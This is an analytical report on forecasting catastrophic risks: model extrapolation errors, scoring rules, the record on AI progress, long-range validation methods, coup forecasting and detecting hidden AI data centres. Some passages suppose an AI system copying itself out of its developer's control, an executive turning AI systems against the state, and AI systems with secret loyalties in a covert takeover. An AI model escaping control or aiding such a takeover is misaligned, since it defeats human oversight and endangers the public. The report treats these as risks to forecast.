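The team therefore ran a cleaner test with simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30 to 70 per cent. The team gave the models the first 60 days of data, all from before the measure began, as unlabelled numbers, and the models forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, the team made series that grow in a straight line and then crash. Stronger models did worse on the epidemics and better on the control, which suggests that they do worse only when the growth before a crash is accelerating.

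| Series | How far ahead | Rank correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | furthest of seven points | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
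| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

Some of the results on real data deserve more trust than others. Merrill and colleagues picked COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because they knew that the growth had ended, so those results can't show how often a forecaster would fail this way in practice. For measles, they used all 1,339 usable state seasons from before the vaccine, and the effect still appeared, with stronger models doing better two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse by 12 weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect.

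Both the size of a model and the training that turns it into an assistant seem to contribute to forecasting errors. The team compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without that training, on 100 simulated epidemics. The training made the error at least ten times larger on 41 per cent of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63 per cent for the larger one. A few extreme forecasts raised the larger model's average error to about 10⁵⁴ cases, although the simulated populations had at most a million people.

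Those models weren't told what the numbers measured. Naming the country and the start date reversed the correlation for COVID-19, from −0.49 to 0.39, although the models may have memorized the course of the pandemic. For hyperinflation, naming the episode made no difference, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about such episodes. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

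None of these models could search the web, and most ran with little or no reasoning. Three of the strongest barely improved on long-range measles forecasts when they reasoned at length. A system with search might do better because it could read about a planned vaccination campaign or currency reform, but nobody has reported testing one on these series.

### If the growth continues

In every series where stronger models did worse, the growth ended. Merrill and colleagues didn't test growth that accelerates and never breaks. They expected stronger models to do no worse there, so a test would not have helped them find the cause. But that kind of growth best fits AI's recent past.

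Stronger models would probably do better on such a trend, for the same reason that they did worse on these. In measles forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, only 21 per cent of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90 per cent should have. The forecasts were usually too low, though those of stronger models were less so. Stronger models still scored worse on average because their overestimates were enormous. A warning office that chose the strongest model might therefore miss fewer surges but get more alarms that were far too high.

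A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how wrong a forecast of it can be. Company revenue, the number of attacks and the length of tasks that AI can complete have no such ceiling. For these, an office could ask separately how likely the growth is to stop, and why. Just telling a model that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't improve forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation, and only somewhat improved those of house prices.

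A trend may also break because people acted on a warning. In the simulated epidemics, cases fell because a public-health measure worked. If a forecast of 2,000 attacks persuades utilities to patch their software and only 80 attacks follow, the forecast will get a poor CRPS even though the warning was useful. The office should check what people did in response before it marks the forecast down.

Merrill and colleagues recommend CRPS or a Brier score calculated at many high thresholds. The thresholds would need to be very high. The Brier score favoured stronger models at every threshold the team tried, from the lowest tenth of measles outcomes to the highest. The worst errors were above nearly all the observed outcomes, at values few people would think to ask about.

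### Why rare events barely affect the score

The Brier score also barely penalises forecasters for ruling out rare events. In the earlier example of a hundred dangers, a forecaster who ruled them all out scored only 0.0001 worse than one who gave each its correct probability of 1 per cent. With real questions, results vary so much by chance that it would take about 1,600 independent questions, and about 16 actual disasters, to tell two such forecasters apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors).

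The Brier score is insensitive to differences between the small probabilities of rare disasters because it measures the absolute gap between probabilities. The gap between annual risks of 0.01 and 1 per cent is tiny, although the first means a disaster every 10,000 years on average and the second means one every century. An office that may have to act when the risk reaches a few per cent needs forecasters who can tell these risks apart.

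The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a danger has a true chance of 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.01 per cent does about 65 per cent worse on average than one who says 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent worse on the Brier score. A forecaster who says 0 gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. But even with the logarithmic score, it would take about 640 questions to detect the 0.01 per cent forecaster's error, because detection still depends on disasters happening.

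Forecasts that assume no change also score well when nothing unusual happens. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The formula would still be useless for early warning, because it could never predict a change.

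### The record on AI progress

The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems reached on four measures, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. Three of the measures were written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

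The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to how dangerous people thought AI was in the long run.

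A group that expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most worked in or had studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
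| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was when the result stood at 66.3 per cent. About two-thirds of the forecasters also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This gave them an advantage, because o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent.

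The clearest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most closely related to misuse. Some respondents had judged the test too hard without looking at how quickly scores were rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The median forecaster also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Both misses involved risks that a warning office would most want to forecast correctly, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

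Forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

Few of the questions put to LEAP, the institute's expert panel, have been resolved, but early signs suggest that forecasters are again underestimating AI progress, as in 2022. The median expert expected AI to score 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when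 AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Five months later the institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. The question may still be open because AI has to beat them, but the institute's own projection from the trend came much closer than the panel's forecasts.

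### A 5 per cent chance

According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

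OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Two days later, De Domenico objected in *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that a proposed solution isn't an accepted one. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

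The case grew stronger on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement needed its own check because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem it proves matches the original problem. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for solving the problem.

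On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. This result is less secure because a numerical certificate it depends on had still not been released in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

AI has almost certainly helped to solve at least one Millennium Problem in 2026, but whether AI "solved" it depends on the definition. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him afterwards. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal system, while the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires a system "operating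 independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so November's proofs wouldn't yet resolve the question. In June its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Some experts see no reason to expect forecasters to keep underestimating AI. Events that forecasters put at 5 per cent should happen one time in 20, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so several misses may count as only one. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results always came together, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, or one in 43, which is unlikely but believable.

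Correlation between the misses makes the record less damning, but it doesn't explain why the misses continued. The experts on LEAP and the forecasters of summer 2026 had already seen AI beat expectations and still guessed low, which makes a single stroke of bad luck harder to believe.

Base rates offer a better explanation. Between 2000 and the summer of 2026, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, which is about 4 per cent a year. A forecaster who started from that rate and adjusted it a little would say 5 per cent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a similar estimate. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year over 15 years. These numbers make sense if the future resembles the past, but the models kept improving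 as companies spent more on computing power. There was also more specific evidence. Martin Hairer told NPR that mathematicians had long expected Navier–Stokes to be the next problem solved, and that everyone agreed about it.

The obvious alternative is to extend the trend, and in the 2022 tournament no group's forecasts clearly beat a formula that did this. But this method can guess too low. Many people in Epoch's survey extended the revenue trend at two or three times a year, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. AI progress can also fall short of forecasts. People in the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that on an earlier set of questions, forecasters were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and the number of publications. The AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, has said it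 overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

A third possibility is that forecasters avoid extreme predictions. This could explain their low forecasts of growth, but it fits poorly with their overly high forecasts for green hydrogen and public concern about AI. It also doesn't fit the absurdly high inflation that language models forecast when they were given only a column of numbers. The same kind of system may extrapolate a curve too far and still give low odds when a question in words prompts it to look for precedents. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

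The evidence favours the base-rate explanation, but an office can't correct the error by telling a model to expect faster progress. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to adopt this view raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications. A more useful check would be to get one forecast from precedent and another from the trend, then have an analyst find out why they differ. This works only where there is a trend to extend. Epoch suggests that the 2025 forecasters did worse on AI's real-world effects partly because they had less good data on them, and there is no such data for a disaster that has never happened.

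## Long horizons and questions that resolve slowly

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035. If one forecaster gives AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then and another gives it 20 per cent, no one can tell today which to trust more on that question. Legislatures need years of warning, so the forecasts most useful to them are also the hardest to check.

Argument doesn't reliably settle such disagreements. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

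Old forecasts are of limited help in judging how accurate long-range forecasts are. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, people on both sides of the debate mostly pick a few old predictions that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight, and a proper experiment would take at least ten years. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy also notes that others can't be checked, sometimes because nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. A question about AI's score on a particular test in 2035 could easily become impossible to check for the same reason.

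### How accuracy falls with distance

As noted earlier, superforecasters discriminated as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar result for accuracy, with superforecasters at 300 days beating regular forecasters at 100. It adds that this might not hold for other subjects, since information about the weather becomes outdated in days while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

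The longest test began as a sideline to Tetlock's early work on expert judgement. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

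| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other participants' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the score for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

At those rates, forecasting 25 years ahead instead of 5 adds about 0.04 to the Brier score on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders. Some of that increase is unavoidable because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, so someone who always forecast "no change" would also have scored worse at longer horizons.

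The specialists on nuclear weapons beat a formula that used the true base rates, which nobody could have known at the time. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the other participants. Specialists did no better than other participants on questions about borders.

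Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and the participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of 10 points, so participants had to round small risks, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Some questions about AI also concern subjects that change slowly, such as which countries will have advanced chip factories, but questions about what AI models will be able to do do not.

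The 1997 group also forecast the chance of nuclear war, up to 100 years ahead. Specialists put the chance at 11 per cent by 2022 and the others at 18 per cent, so the specialists scored better when no nuclear war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Their better score doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' forecasts for later dates, which are almost the same (29 and 30 per cent by 2047, and 40 and 42 per cent by 2097).

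Recent measurements of AI systems cover much shorter periods. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results for open prediction-market questions every two days in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, four language models read the saved results in date order and made a forecast at each step, as if the questions were still open. Their accuracy stayed about the same over two weeks, though one would expect forecasts to improve as the event came closer. All four models did better on questions with 10 to 14 days left than on those with 2 to 5 days left, but there were only 21 of the shorter ones. The most likely explanation is that the models kept missing information that traders had.

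A model's accuracy on two-week forecasts does not show how accurate it will be at three months, let alone ten years. As the measles forecasts and the simulated game worlds showed, a model that leads at short range can fall behind at longer range. An agency that chose its forecaster on two-week results could choose the wrong one for longer questions.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge a long-range forecast before its deadline.

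### Short-term indicators

The Forecasting Research Institute's "conditional trees" link a distant question to nearer ones. An interviewer asks someone who worries about an AI catastrophe which event in the next few years would change their mind most. Forecasters estimate the probability of that event, and the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. Adding further events along each branch produces the tree.

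Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's control by 2028. If the copying happens, she would raise her 2050 forecast to 26 per cent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 6 per cent. These forecasts are consistent, since 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.

They also show how informative the indicator is. If her probabilities are right, her expected Brier score on the 2050 question is 0.09 today and 0.0836 once she knows what happened by 2028. That improvement of about 7 per cent is a lot for one question about an event 22 years earlier. An indicator that would move her forecast only to 11 or 9.75 per cent would improve the expected score by 0.03 per cent, so it would hardly be worth asking about. An indicator can be informative without causing the catastrophe.

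The 20 per cent forecast for the indicator can be scored in 2028, but the 26 and 6 per cent forecasts, which connect the indicator to the catastrophe, can't be scored until 2050. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting escapes could still be quite wrong about what they lead to.

An indicator can settle an argument only if both sides agree on what it would mean. If an AI escape in 2028 would raise an optimist's estimate of the risk from 2 to 4 per cent and a pessimist's from 30 to 60, they will still disagree afterwards. A takeover with few visible signs might also happen without triggering any of the indicators.

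An agency that wants AI to fill in the tree may also get worse estimates than it would from top superforecasters. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still behind those forecasters on conditional questions, and they expected it to improve gradually.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Another method, reciprocal scoring, works even if the question never resolves. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how closely they predict the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully should do the same, because her best estimate of the truth is then also her best guess at their median.

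Paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts rewards effort on questions that won't resolve for decades. At best, though, it measures what careful people would conclude from the evidence they share. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. If two groups of them had been paid to predict each other's forecasts, both would presumably have said about 2 per cent and received full marks, even though AI later reached gold-medal level.

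Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know, which is a serious fault in a warning system. Suppose an engineer knows of an unpatched flaw at a water utility and thinks the chance of a successful attack is 30 per cent. She expects the other group, which hasn't heard of the flaw, to say 5 per cent. If the organiser pays her for matching their forecast, she has an incentive to say 5 per cent too.

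The method is even weaker with language models. Two copies of one model would predict each other very well because they share their training, and different companies' models also tend to make the same errors. An organiser could pair a group of models with a group of people, but accurate predictions would then show only that each group understood the other's views, which it could do without sharing them.

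### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible as soon as a system answers. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and an 8 per cent chance of one by 2035. Any catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the second probability can't be lower than the first, and at least one of the answers is wrong.

The agency learns immediately from the 2-point gap that the errors in the two answers add up to at least 2 points, so at least one answer is off by 1 point or more. But the real errors may be much larger. If the true figures were 25 and 40 per cent, the answers would be off by 15 and 32 points, and the gap would still be 2. A system that answered 1 and 2 per cent would pass the check and be even further from those figures.

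Chance can also produce a gap this small, since the same system can give quite different answers from one run to the next. Averaging many runs of each question would show whether the contradiction persists. If it does, the system is consistently biased on at least one of the questions.

A weaker check concerns how risk builds up. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance over T periods is

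P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10 per cent risk in every five years therefore becomes 19 per cent over ten years and 41 per cent over 25. In the 25-year study, most people whose five-year forecast was 10 per cent or more gave longer-range forecasts below what the formula implied. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that these forecasters stayed too close to their first number. Such forecasts can still be consistent if the forecaster believes that the risk will fall. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 12 per cent chance by 2051 is assuming that nearly all the danger comes in the first five years. That may be defensible, but the agency should ask for the reason.

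Correcting contradictions between related forecasts can improve accuracy, at least on ordinary questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a model write related versions of ForecastBench questions. These covered, for example, the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives whose probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, and a series of looser and stricter thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecast each version separately. A smaller model, trained on settled questions, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the forecasts together.

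On 1,587 test questions, the size of the contradictions fell by 82 to 90 per cent, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent with it. Contradictions are presumably useful mainly as a reason to look at the evidence again.

Consistency alone is weak evidence that forecasts are accurate. In the same tests, a language model without the special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. A supplier could remove contradictions from its own forecasts in the same way and pass any consistency check it expected, so an agency should write its own related questions, keep them secret and ask them on different days.

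### Replaying the past

The remaining substitute is backtesting. A tester picks a past date, asks the system about later events whose outcomes are now known, and lets it use only information that was available before that date. This gives a score within hours, but the method works only if no information from after that date reaches the system.

A model trained on news from 2025 may have memorized what happened that year, and filtering its searches won't change that. Testers therefore usually ask only about events after the model's training ended. They can also have the model answer without searching, because a suspiciously good score would suggest that its training data included the outcomes.

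Search results are harder to clean. A web page can keep its old date after its text has changed, so a preview of a football match may contain the final score. Even if the tester saves the old text, today's search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened afterwards. Filters can also remove too much. In an earlier benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, a filter with access to the answers withheld an award forecast because it was right, even though it was published two days before the announcement.

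Tao and colleagues tested whether date filters keep later information out of search results. They took 60 settled questions and repeated the searches they had made while the questions were open, telling the search services to return only pages from before the original date. The results all but revealed the outcome for 43 per cent of the questions with Serper, 60 per cent with Tavily and 92 per cent with Exa. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.224 using the results Tavily had returned at the time. With the date-filtered results, it scored 0.137 using Tavily and 0.080 using Exa. A buyer who relied on the Exa test would have thought the forecaster's error was about a third of its true size.

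Yuan and colleagues also relied on a search service's date filter, though a different one, so their scores may be inflated. Their comparison of forecasts before and after revision is more reliable than the scores, because both sets of forecasts used the same evidence.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are designed to close these leaks. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, which reconstructs the information available on a chosen past date. It combines about 20 million news pages captured before that date with live web pages screened by another model. That model is given neither the question nor the answer, and it rejected 16 per cent of the pages. ForecastGym doesn't need this reconstruction because its search results were saved while the questions were still open.

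| | Wang and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 287, asked as of 1 July 2026 | 150, opened on 14 September 2026 |
| Time ahead | 2 to 184 days, median 62 | up to 14 days |
| Models' accuracy | 51.8 to 58.4 on the Brier Index, where guesswork scores 50 | Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244, where guesswork scores 0.25 |
| Compared with market prices | six of eight models between 1.8 points below and 2.7 above, on 54 questions | all four models worse than the market's 0.176 |

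FABench's figures suggest that its search leaked little information about outcomes. The archive of old news, which can't contain later events, gave about four-fifths of the improvement that models got from the archive and the web combined. Without any search, the best model scored 55.0, so none seems to have known the answers from training. Hindsight is more likely to have affected the choice of questions, because some of the agents that wrote them could see the outcomes.

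The benchmarks gave different results against the market, probably because they tested different things. FABench let its agents make up to 100 searches or page views per question, while ForecastGym's models had to work from the saved results. Many of FABench's markets were also small. The questions it took from Polymarket had a median trading volume of about $10,400, so matching the price may not have been very hard.

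In ForecastGym, changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the gap between the best and worst of the four models was 0.027. Tao and colleagues also had a model diagnose the forecasts that did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasters never saw as to evidence they misread. An agency should therefore test a forecaster together with the search service it will use.

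Better search won't fix every error. On about a quarter of FABench's questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, with or without search. In one case every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening weekend, so searching turned up the same mistake. Search could fail in the same way if most commentators dismissed a real AI danger.

Replay gives testers scores sooner, but a clean replay can only test forecasts as far ahead as the time since the model's training data ended. The strongest models in FABench were trained on data up to April or June 2026, so a clean replay of them in December could test forecasts only six to eight months ahead. A ten-year replay would need a model trained on no data from after 2016. Astral Codex Ten describes the dream experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast from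 there. A model trained only on old text would have less training data and would probably be a weaker forecaster than the one an agency wants to buy.

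## Forecasting what someone is hiding

People who plot a coup, build a secret AI system or break into a water utility try to hide what they are doing, unlike candidates in an election. They can also react to being tracked, which a storm can't. If they learn that an agency monitors electricity use, they can buy generators to avoid detection. They can destroy evidence or plant misleading evidence. They also choose the date, and will probably prefer a holiday weekend or a week when people are distracted by another crisis. If the agency publishes its forecasts, they can wait for the probability to fall.

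Forecasters can still say something about hidden plans. States usually conceal nuclear weapons programmes, yet the specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study beat a base-rate formula at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. A country can hide a laboratory more easily than it can hide its enemies, its wealth or its supply of physicists. Secrets also leak, sometimes through insiders who bet on them in prediction markets. But such clues usually suggest who might act, and seldom when.

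### Coups

Political scientists have published yearly coup forecasts since at least 2012. A typical model starts from a table that lists, for each country and year, facts available at the time and whether a coup followed. Software finds which facts tended to come before coups and applies the pattern to this year's facts. The model in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* uses records of rulers and elections, data on which ethnic groups hold power, ratings of democratic institutions, and World Bank figures on infant mortality, mobile phones and internet use. Infant mortality presumably indicates poverty and weak government. A student project in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* adds government revenue, military spending and IMF loans, because a government short of money may struggle to pay its officers.

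These models rank countries by coup risk fairly well. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) reports an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that had a coup in some year and one that didn't, the model gave the higher risk to the country with the coup about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

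Most of the alarms would still be false. On another measure, which tracks the share of alarms that are right, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.05 for 2007 to 2016. Roughly, 2 to 5 of every 100 alarms would come before a coup, averaged over strict and loose alarm levels. This is better than chance because coups are so rare. If 2 of 160 countries have a coup in a given year, random alarms would be right about 1 per cent of the time.

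The models are worse at predicting when a coup will happen. An earlier system, described in Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), combined seven models that each estimated whether a country was at risk of an irregular change of leader at all and, if so, when the change would come. In Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* (2017), two of the same researchers used similar tools to rank 161 countries. They gave Thailand, Burundi and Turkey a higher risk than Canada or Australia, but wrote that anticipating exactly when a coup will occur is generally difficult. Infant mortality barely changes from one month to the next, so it can't help predict the month of a coup. CoupCast, a system described in *Predicting Regime Change*, did give each national leader a probability for every month. But a risk of 12 per cent a year, spread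 evenly, is only about 1 per cent a month, which is too low for an embassy to evacuate its staff.

Base rates for coups can also change quickly. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called coups extremely rare and becoming rarer. Seven African countries then had nine coups between 2020 and 2023, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024). CoupCast's original data files stop in August 2021, according to the project history *CoupCast*, so they miss the coups of 2022 and 2023.

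There is no usable base rate for an AI-assisted seizure of power in a rich democracy. If 40 rich democracies had each gone 50 years without a successful coup, that would be 2,000 country-years with no event. A common rule of thumb divides 3 by that number, which gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent a year for each country. Across all 40, the chance of a successful coup somewhere could then be as high as 6 per cent a year or close to zero, and the record would be consistent with either.

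The historical record also consists of coups that needed many conspirators, and an AI-assisted coup might not. A coup model rates Canada and Australia as low risk partly because they are rich and well governed, and they would still be both on the day an AI company's executive turned the company's systems against the state.

RAND's question also defines a coup too narrowly for takeovers that use AI. Under its definition, a state perpetrator must use illegal and overt tactics to overthrow the chief executive. A company boss isn't a state perpetrator, a president who used AI to stay in office illegally would already be the chief executive, and using AI systems with secret loyalties wouldn't be an overt tactic. If an agency copied this wording, its question could resolve as "no" after a successful takeover. It would be better to ask about visible steps that make a takeover easier, such as whether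 an army will let one person control its AI systems without a second approval. LEAP's question about democratic backsliding at least concerns something people can observe.

### Secret AI projects

A secret AI project, such as a state training a powerful model in breach of a treaty, needs thousands of chips, so it is harder to hide than a plot among a few people. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a race between technologies for hiding weapons programmes and technologies for finding them, and warns that AI could speed up both.

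Power use is the most visible sign. Chips produce a great deal of heat, and the cooling equipment of large data centres is hard to hide from satellites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this sign fades as a facility gets smaller. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

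| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting small data centres.

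Electricity records could help find hidden data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US has at least 137. A state could also generate its own power off the grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need less than 10 MW in about five and a half years.

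The best time to detect a hidden data centre depends on where it is. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre on the seabed might be completely hidden once it was running, but that satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would be much more likely to catch it during construction. A data centre in an ordinary industrial building is easier to build unnoticed but may be easier to spot afterwards. Even a perfect analysis of a known data centre may not reveal who uses it, according to a warning from Epoch AI quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*.

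**Chip purchases** leave a trail of sales and customs records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, used procurement records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities had bought. But Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, while direct evidence covers only about 300,000. These chips are probably spread among many buyers rather than held by one secret project, but they show that large numbers of chips can escape the records.

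**Staff movements** are harder to count. A large project needs specialists, and an analyst might notice that several had left their jobs without announcing new ones. Interviews, spies and whistleblowers could reveal more, but a smaller facility has fewer people who might talk.

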